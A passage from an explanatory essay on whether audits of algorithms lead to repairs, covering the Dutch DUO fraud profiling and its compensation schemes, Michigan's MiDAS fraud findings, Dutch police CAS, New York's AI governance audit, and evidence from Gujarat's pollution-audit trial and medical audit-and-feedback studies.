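The government set aside €61 million, with €47 million for the students and €14 million for administration. That money covers refunds but not damages. In April 2026 a new minister accepted that the state was also liable for damages, and set out a second scheme in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

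| Group | Approximate size | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit, but no fine or repayment demand | 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited during the 2009–2012 pilots | Up to 4,000 | One of the same offers, if they come forward |

A student who chooses an individual assessment has to prove the loss, gives up the €2,000 offer and may end up with less. DUO doesn't have accurate records of the people in the pilots, so it can't write to them. Because records were missing, the minister had earlier been able to send personal letters of apology to only about 5,000 students whose data were still usable.

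The second scheme should cost about €80 million, half of it for administration. Roughly €54 million of the two schemes' combined €141 million will be spent on running them. DUO began paying refunds in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028, so a student it fined in 2012 could wait 16 years for a refund. The last damages payments are due in 2030.

DUO will handle the damages claims itself, although students questioned whether it could be objective. The minister replied that one agency could deal with refunds and damages together, and reserved €4 million for independent legal help. The ministry will report progress to parliament, but it hasn't arranged for an outside auditor to check that everyone gets the right amount.

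The government still considers some form of risk-based checking necessary. It has promised to have independent experts review DUO's next risk-profiling algorithm and to test it periodically once it is in use.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated more of the decision than DUO did. In October 2013, its MiDAS system began issuing fraud findings without human review. It also checked claims going back six years, some of them from 2007. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds and added penalties. Bridge Michigan describes a woman near Detroit who declared bankruptcy and an electrician who was told he owed $13,000.

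Michigan later acknowledged that MiDAS had been wrong in 93% of the fraud findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state had already confirmed more than 20,000 false findings when it settled a federal lawsuit and agreed to review more of them.

The agency announced the results in August 2017. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and that 85% of the accusations were reversed. Michigan Public (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The two accounts may count different things, but by either figure most of the findings were wrong. The agency promised $20.8 million in refunds. The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before.

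As in the DUO case, people didn't have to complain first to benefit. Michigan Public reports that the review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. However, the agency was checking its own decisions, and Democrats in the state legislature objected that there had been little transparency.

The refunds returned money the state had taken but did not compensate people for other harms, such as bankruptcy. Claimants had sought damages since 2015 in a separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, but the state's Supreme Court did not rule that they could do so until July 2022. The legislature then provided $20 million, the two sides announced a settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automated findings. Ford School (2024), a University of Michigan explainer, puts the number of claimants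 at about 3,000. The settlement averages roughly $6,700 per claimant before legal fees and leaves out most of the people whose findings the agency had reversed.

It is less clear how far Michigan repaired MiDAS. The disputed findings end in August 2015, but the system kept running. Soon after the federal settlement, the state reported that a software fault might have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers.

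### Nine Dutch algorithms

In both of those cases, people outside the agency had to force it to address the problem. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the national government's spending and management, looked for problems on its own initiative. It tested nine algorithms at nine organisations against a set of basic requirements it had written. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three passed.

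The government answered parliament's questions about the results that October, in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022).

| Algorithm that failed | Main shortcoming | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Police system for forecasting crime | No check for bias | Police had taken most of the measures but hadn't documented them well enough; they would look at every point |
| Migration directorate's search for people already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what | Doubted that a simple search tool was high-risk, but promised an impact analysis |
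| Passport photo checker | The agency couldn't verify that the tool judged photos correctly | An official makes the decision, and the tool only advises |
| Tools for COVID-19 business support, housing benefit and state pensions | Weak IT controls | A general plan to improve IT management across government |

These were mostly promises or objections, and some would be hard to check later. For instance, a general plan for IT management doesn't commit the pensions office to fixing its own controls by a set date.

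Passing the audit didn't guarantee good results. One of the three algorithms that passed compares databases and alerts local councils when someone on welfare may not be entitled to it. The government had no figures on how often councils followed up these alerts or whether the alerts were correct. After the audit, the social affairs ministry asked for more information about this.

The outcome is clearest for the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divided each area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimated where certain crimes were likely. The Court found that the police weren't checking whether the system discriminated, but did not establish that it did. The justice minister responded by asking the police to record their checks more carefully, and the police set up a working group on the Court's recommendations.

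CAS stayed in use for another three and a half years. *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, records that the police began phasing it out on 1 December 2025, after one of their regular evaluations. Few people seem to have noticed until the newspaper *NRC* reported it in February 2026. Van Weel (2026), the justice minister at the time, afterwards told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme* that CAS no longer met current standards and that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth, and conceded that its exact value to police work had been unclear.

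So poor record-keeping wasn't the only problem. But Van Weel credited an internal quality programme that had begun about 18 months earlier, and didn't mention the Court. The audit may have helped prompt that programme. The police also stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as income and age, in CAS after 2022, the year of the audit. Van Weel didn't explain the timing, and noted that the police had changed CAS several times over the years, partly because of outside concerns.

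Nobody received compensation. CAS scored places, so there is no list of people to compensate, though Van Weel accepted that its results might have led to closer policing of some neighbourhoods. He also told parliament that the data came from the neighbourhood statistics and from crimes that citizens and businesses had reported, but the register also lists the number of known suspects living nearby. Who the police suspect depends partly on where they look, so this input could have reinforced earlier bias.

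### New York's auditor returns

In February 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, governed their use of AI. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. The Comptroller recommended adopting such a framework, finding the gaps in existing policy, and writing policies to fill them.

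The Comptroller's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. As of that April, Smart Cities Dive reports, the city had "partially implemented" all three. The label covers very different amounts of progress:

| Done or under way | Still missing |
|---|---|
| Definitions of AI, though disagreement persists | Rules on which uses are acceptable |
| A citywide steering committee | Requirements for approving a tool |
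| Preliminary guidance on generative AI | Procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias |
| A risk assessment process, still in development and partly voluntary | A complete inventory of tools |
| An annual report on tools, based on what agencies declare | A formal way for the public to raise concerns |

The left-hand column lists mostly meetings and documents. The items on the right are more likely to reveal a faulty tool, but the city hadn't finished them three and a half years after the audit, even though it had published an AI plan with 37 actions in October 2023.

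The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could be an improvement, but the count doesn't show how many tools agencies left out. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) also reports that the city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

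The follow-up is valuable because the same auditor checked the same recommendations. But it tested governance, so it doesn't show whether any particular tool treated people better in 2026 than in 2023.

### Comparing the outcomes

| | DUO | Michigan | Dutch police (CAS) | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem made public | June 2023 | Lawsuit in 2015 | May 2022 | February 2023 |
| Who forced the change | Journalists, then a court | Claimants, through the courts | The police credit their own review | The Comptroller, and later the city council |
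| What happened to the system | Profiling stopped at once; a new profile is planned | The disputed automated findings ended in August 2015; MiDAS kept running | Phased out from December 2025 | Rules partly written |
| Refunds | September 2025 to 2028 | Announced August 2017 | None | None |
| Damages | Due to finish by 2030 | Final approval January 2024 | None | None |
| Who checked the remedy | DUO and its ministry, which report to parliament | The agency reviewed its own findings | The police | The Comptroller, on governance only |

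Repaying people took much longer than stopping a system. DUO stopped its profiling within days of the news reports but took more than two years to pay the first refunds, because the government had to investigate, settle its legal position and work out each student's case. Michigan paid refunds sooner, then fought the claim for damages for years.

The two agencies that repaid people had also made decisions about named individuals and kept enough records to find most of them. After a court ruled out DUO's evidence, the minister could also expect to lose thousands of similar cases, and paying everyone was cheaper than fighting each case. The audits of CAS and of New York's agencies produced nothing that an individual could use as easily in court.

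Like the company cases, these four can't show how often governments fix the problems that audits find. DUO and MiDAS are well documented because they became scandals, and a scandal puts far more pressure on a government than an ordinary audit report does.

The Court of Audit's nine algorithms aren't a fair sample either, because it chose ones that seemed risky. It told parliament that it couldn't estimate what share of all government algorithms would fail, partly because no central list of them existed, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2023). In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the public register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

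Even a careful selection can miss the worst case. The Court did not include DUO's risk profile among the nine algorithms it picked in 2022, though the profile was in use at the time. Still, retesting all nine, including the three that passed, would give a better idea of what usually happens after an audit than the DUO or MiDAS cases can.

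## What makes an audit change behaviour?

Retesting all nine Dutch algorithms would show how many faults the government had fixed, but not how many it would have fixed without an audit. To learn that, researchers would have to audit randomly chosen organisations and compare them with others they didn't audit. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for AI. The closest recent study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), had 71 people look for faults in generative AI with and without an AI assistant. Their success rate per attempt rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the assistant, though 35 of the 71 found nothing with or without it. This is useful evidence about finding faults, but the study didn't measure whether anyone fixed them.

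Better evidence comes from pollution control and health care, where auditing is older and researchers have run randomised trials.

### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). An honest audit of a typical factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

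Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. The researchers picked about half at random and changed how their audits worked:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
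- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Rechecking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits, and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that the engineers recheck at least one is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

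Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked factories that still hired their own auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
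| Dust and soot readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories where the central fund paid them, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Part of this drop came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the drop shrank to about a ninth of a standard deviation, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

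Factories seem to have cut pollution because of the regulator's penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For factories less than 50% over the limit, the share was under 10%. The dirtiest factories therefore risked the most from an honest audit, and they made nearly all of the reductions. The researchers didn't vary the penalties at random, so this is weaker evidence than the result on false readings.

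The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to repair a fault. Let $q$ be the chance that an audit reports the fault, $r$ the chance that a regulator then acts, $P$ the penalty and $c$ the cost of the repair. The company has a financial reason to make the repair if

$$q \times r \times P > c$$

Suppose an audit has a 90% chance of reporting a fault, the fine is $100,000 and the repair costs $20,000. If the regulator acts on 5% of reports, the expected fine is $4,500, and the company saves money by leaving the fault alone. If the regulator acts on 70%, the expected fine is $63,000, more than the repair costs. Better auditors raise only the chance that the fault is reported. New York's hiring law sets no fine for a biased tool, so even a perfect audit could change a company's behaviour only through embarrassment or other laws.

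### How far Gujarat carries over

The same conflict of interest exists for employers in New York and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which also choose and pay their auditors. Regulators in both places could assign auditors and collect the fees without first settling any technical question about AI.

Rechecking an audit of a hiring tool would be harder than rechecking the pollution audits in Gujarat, where engineers took their own samples, usually within about ten days, and measured the same pollutants in the same way. A second auditor of a hiring tool would probably receive the same spreadsheet as the first, and so could find bad arithmetic but not whether the employer had removed awkward rows before handing the data over, a risk that New York's auditors described. A proper recheck would need direct access to the employer's or vendor's records. Duflo and colleagues also suggest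 longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a large AI system would.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped on its own. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have started bribing the engineers who did the rechecks.

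A similar trial of AI audits would need many organisations. Suppose organisations normally fix 30% of the faults that audits find, and a better system would raise this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 90 organisations in each group, assuming each has one main fault. Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organisations that had posted audits under New York's law, so the city would have to enforce the law much better before anyone could run the trial there.

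### Feedback without a threat

Audits can also change behaviour without the threat of a fine. In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring how well professionals follow a standard and giving them the results. *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Most trials involved doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests.

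Feedback typically has a small effect. Across 558 outcomes in 177 trials, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement. The average was 6.2 points when the reviewers gave larger trials more weight. If doctors followed a guideline for 60 patients in every 100, feedback might raise that to about 66. This may slightly overstate the effect of feedback, because many trials combined it with training or reminders, and 39% of trials had a high risk of bias.

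Some kinds of feedback did better than others. Cochrane found larger effects when:

- the data covered the individual doctor and not the whole team;
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark, because comparison with the average made no clear difference;
- a respected colleague delivered the results, in conversation as well as in writing;
- the feedback came with a specific plan for improvement.

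Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, contrary to the reviewers' expectations. Most of these comparisons are between different trials, so the features may not have caused the differences. For example, researchers might have chosen repeated feedback for habits that were especially hard to change. The finding also isn't a reason to avoid follow-up audits of AI, because their main purpose is to check whether a repair worked.

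These results apply best to the people who work with an AI system. Barcelona Activa could show each analyst how often they shortlist men and women, alongside the figures for its most even-handed analysts, and suggest what to do differently. An improvement of a few points would be worth having at that price. The trials are much weaker evidence for how companies would respond. A doctor can prescribe differently the next morning and usually loses nothing, whereas a software company may have to retrain a model that is making money.

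### Independence, access and publicity

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who led the work on SMACTR, later studied audits by people outside the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in fields from accounting to nursing homes to find lessons for AI. The table lists some of the studies it cites.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
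| Auditors don't sell the client other services | Car-testing stations with more to sell were likelier to pass cars that broke emissions rules | Such sales didn't affect one kind of independent financial report |
| Auditors rotate between clients | In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before | A new auditor has to learn the business from scratch |
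| Inspectors arrive unannounced | Surprise visits gave better information about care in nursing homes | Announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems |
| Auditors need training or a licence | In a randomised trial, training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent | Changes in licensing rules had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants |
| The public sees the results | Food businesses complied more after one disclosure law | Other schemes had no effect, and some restaurant grades crept upwards |

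Auditor independence has the strongest support because it is the only factor here backed by a large randomised trial of auditors' incentives. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also recommend an oversight board modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning consulting fees from the company.

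The same board could decide who counts as a qualified auditor. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics, who may favour novel questions over those that matter to the people affected. Accreditation won't achieve much by itself, though. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed false readings when the factories were paying them.

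The effect of auditors' access to information is harder to judge. Every established audit system in the review gives auditors some privileged access, and Raji and colleagues consider the lack of it the greatest weakness of AI auditing, but they don't cite a trial in which auditors with more access got more faults fixed. They also suspect that access may matter only when the auditor is independent, because a company can let in a friendly auditor and control what the auditor sees. In one case they cite, managers screened the information and interviews that PricewaterhouseCoopers used to check working conditions, and the audits missed several major violations.

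Some auditors prefer to work without inside access for this reason. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it. One of them, a journalist, argued that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the company decides what the auditor sees, while it is the system's outputs that affect people. The tests of Meta's housing ads partly support this view, since researchers found the repair's drawbacks using an ordinary advertiser's account. But no outsider could have tested the council's fraud tool this way.

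Outside auditors also need protection. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, which the Commission called inaccurate. Auditors also worry that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, might make it a crime to collect data against a website's terms of service. The journalist who distrusted inside access wanted an exemption from this law more than any new right to platforms' data. An exemption would cost little and wouldn't depend on platforms' goodwill.

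The evidence on publicity is mixed. It probably helped after Gender Shades, which named three competitors at once, but New York's employers could avoid it by not posting their audits. US accounting law has a cleverer arrangement, in which the oversight board keeps a defect in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes it within 12 months. An AI regulator could make a similar offer, which would give companies a reason to act quickly and let an inspector check the repair. But people harmed before the repair might never learn they had a claim.

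Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from AI and a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted applicants. A register would stop companies from hiding results behind non-disclosure agreements. Complaints can be a good guide to where auditors should look, but people in poorer neighbourhoods may be less likely to complain, so the system with the most complaints won't always be the worst one.

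### What auditors have to work with

Even an independent auditor with full access needs some way to get faults fixed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed people in the field about what they lacked. Ojewale and colleagues report that over 65% said they had an unmet need for the audited organisation to commit to dealing with problems within a set time. This figure reflects opinion more than practice, because only 56 of the survey's 152 respondents had ever taken part in an AI audit. Many of the rest were researchers or campaigners.

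The survey led to six recommendations, including compulsory independent audits, notices to people subject to algorithmic decisions, and a role in audits for the people most likely to be harmed. One calls for ways to respond to reports of harm, but none directly requires organisations to fix the problems that auditors find.

Auditors' tools show the same imbalance. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools, from software packages to checklists. More than 180 help auditors set or manage standards, and more than 110 analyse a system's performance. Fewer than 15 support campaigning for change, and only two are for communicating results. The catalogue has no category for tracking repairs, although an auditor could rerun a performance test to check a repair. The researchers searched mainly in English and counted publicly listed tools, so they will have missed software that companies keep private.

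More software would help only up to a point. One interviewee thought it should be "as important to design the consequences and penalties" as the audit itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes consequences for audits of research that AI systems carry out inside AI companies. An audit can end in a "conditional pass", which names a manager responsible for the repair and sets a deadline. The auditors check the repair once the manager reports that it is complete. Any restrictions the audit imposed stay in force, even during an appeal, until the repair passes that check or the appeal changes them.

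This design would have helped with the council's fraud tool. If the council could not have used the tool until someone had verified the repair, delay would have hurt the council and the software company as well as the applicants. But each company would set the details, including which failures count as severe, in its own safety framework, and nobody seems to have tested the scheme.

### The charge that audits are a ritual

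The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that audits had spread through British public life partly because they reassure people. Auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and the organisation learns to keep the records auditors like to see. Everyone can then follow the process correctly without finding out whether the work is any good.

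Critics of AI audits use the term "audit washing" for when a company uses an audit to make a doubtful product look respectable. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on photographs it collected from the internet. Clearview advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if this claim were true, it wouldn't answer the complaint that Clearview had no right to the photographs.

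Gujarat's old audits fit Power's description of auditing as ritual well. Factories bought reports for less than it would have cost to take the measurements, auditors wrote down numbers just under the limit, and the regulator barely read the reports because it assumed they were wrong. The factories asked a court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up. Yet some of the same audit firms produced much more honest reports once someone else paid them and their work was subject to rechecks. The audits had become a ritual because of how the state had set them up, which the state could change.

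Defenders of internal audits reply that employees have access to a model and its engineers before launch, when outsiders usually don't. *Who Audits the Auditors?* accepts that this access puts internal auditors in a good position to get problems fixed. An outsider would have been unlikely to stop Amazon's hiring algorithm as early as the company's internal review did.

The same closeness makes internal auditors easy to overrule. Raji and colleagues note that Google blocked its own researchers from publishing criticism of large language models and dismissed some of those researchers, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal audits may well lead to more fixes than external ones, but companies hold almost all the evidence and have reasons not to share it.

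Rechecks could help with internal audits too. A company would give an outside body its full list of internal findings, including those it had decided not to fix. Each year, without warning, the outside body would pick a random sample of the findings marked as fixed and repeat the tests on the live system. Internal auditors would keep their early access, and a manager who closed a finding without fixing it would run a real risk of getting caught.
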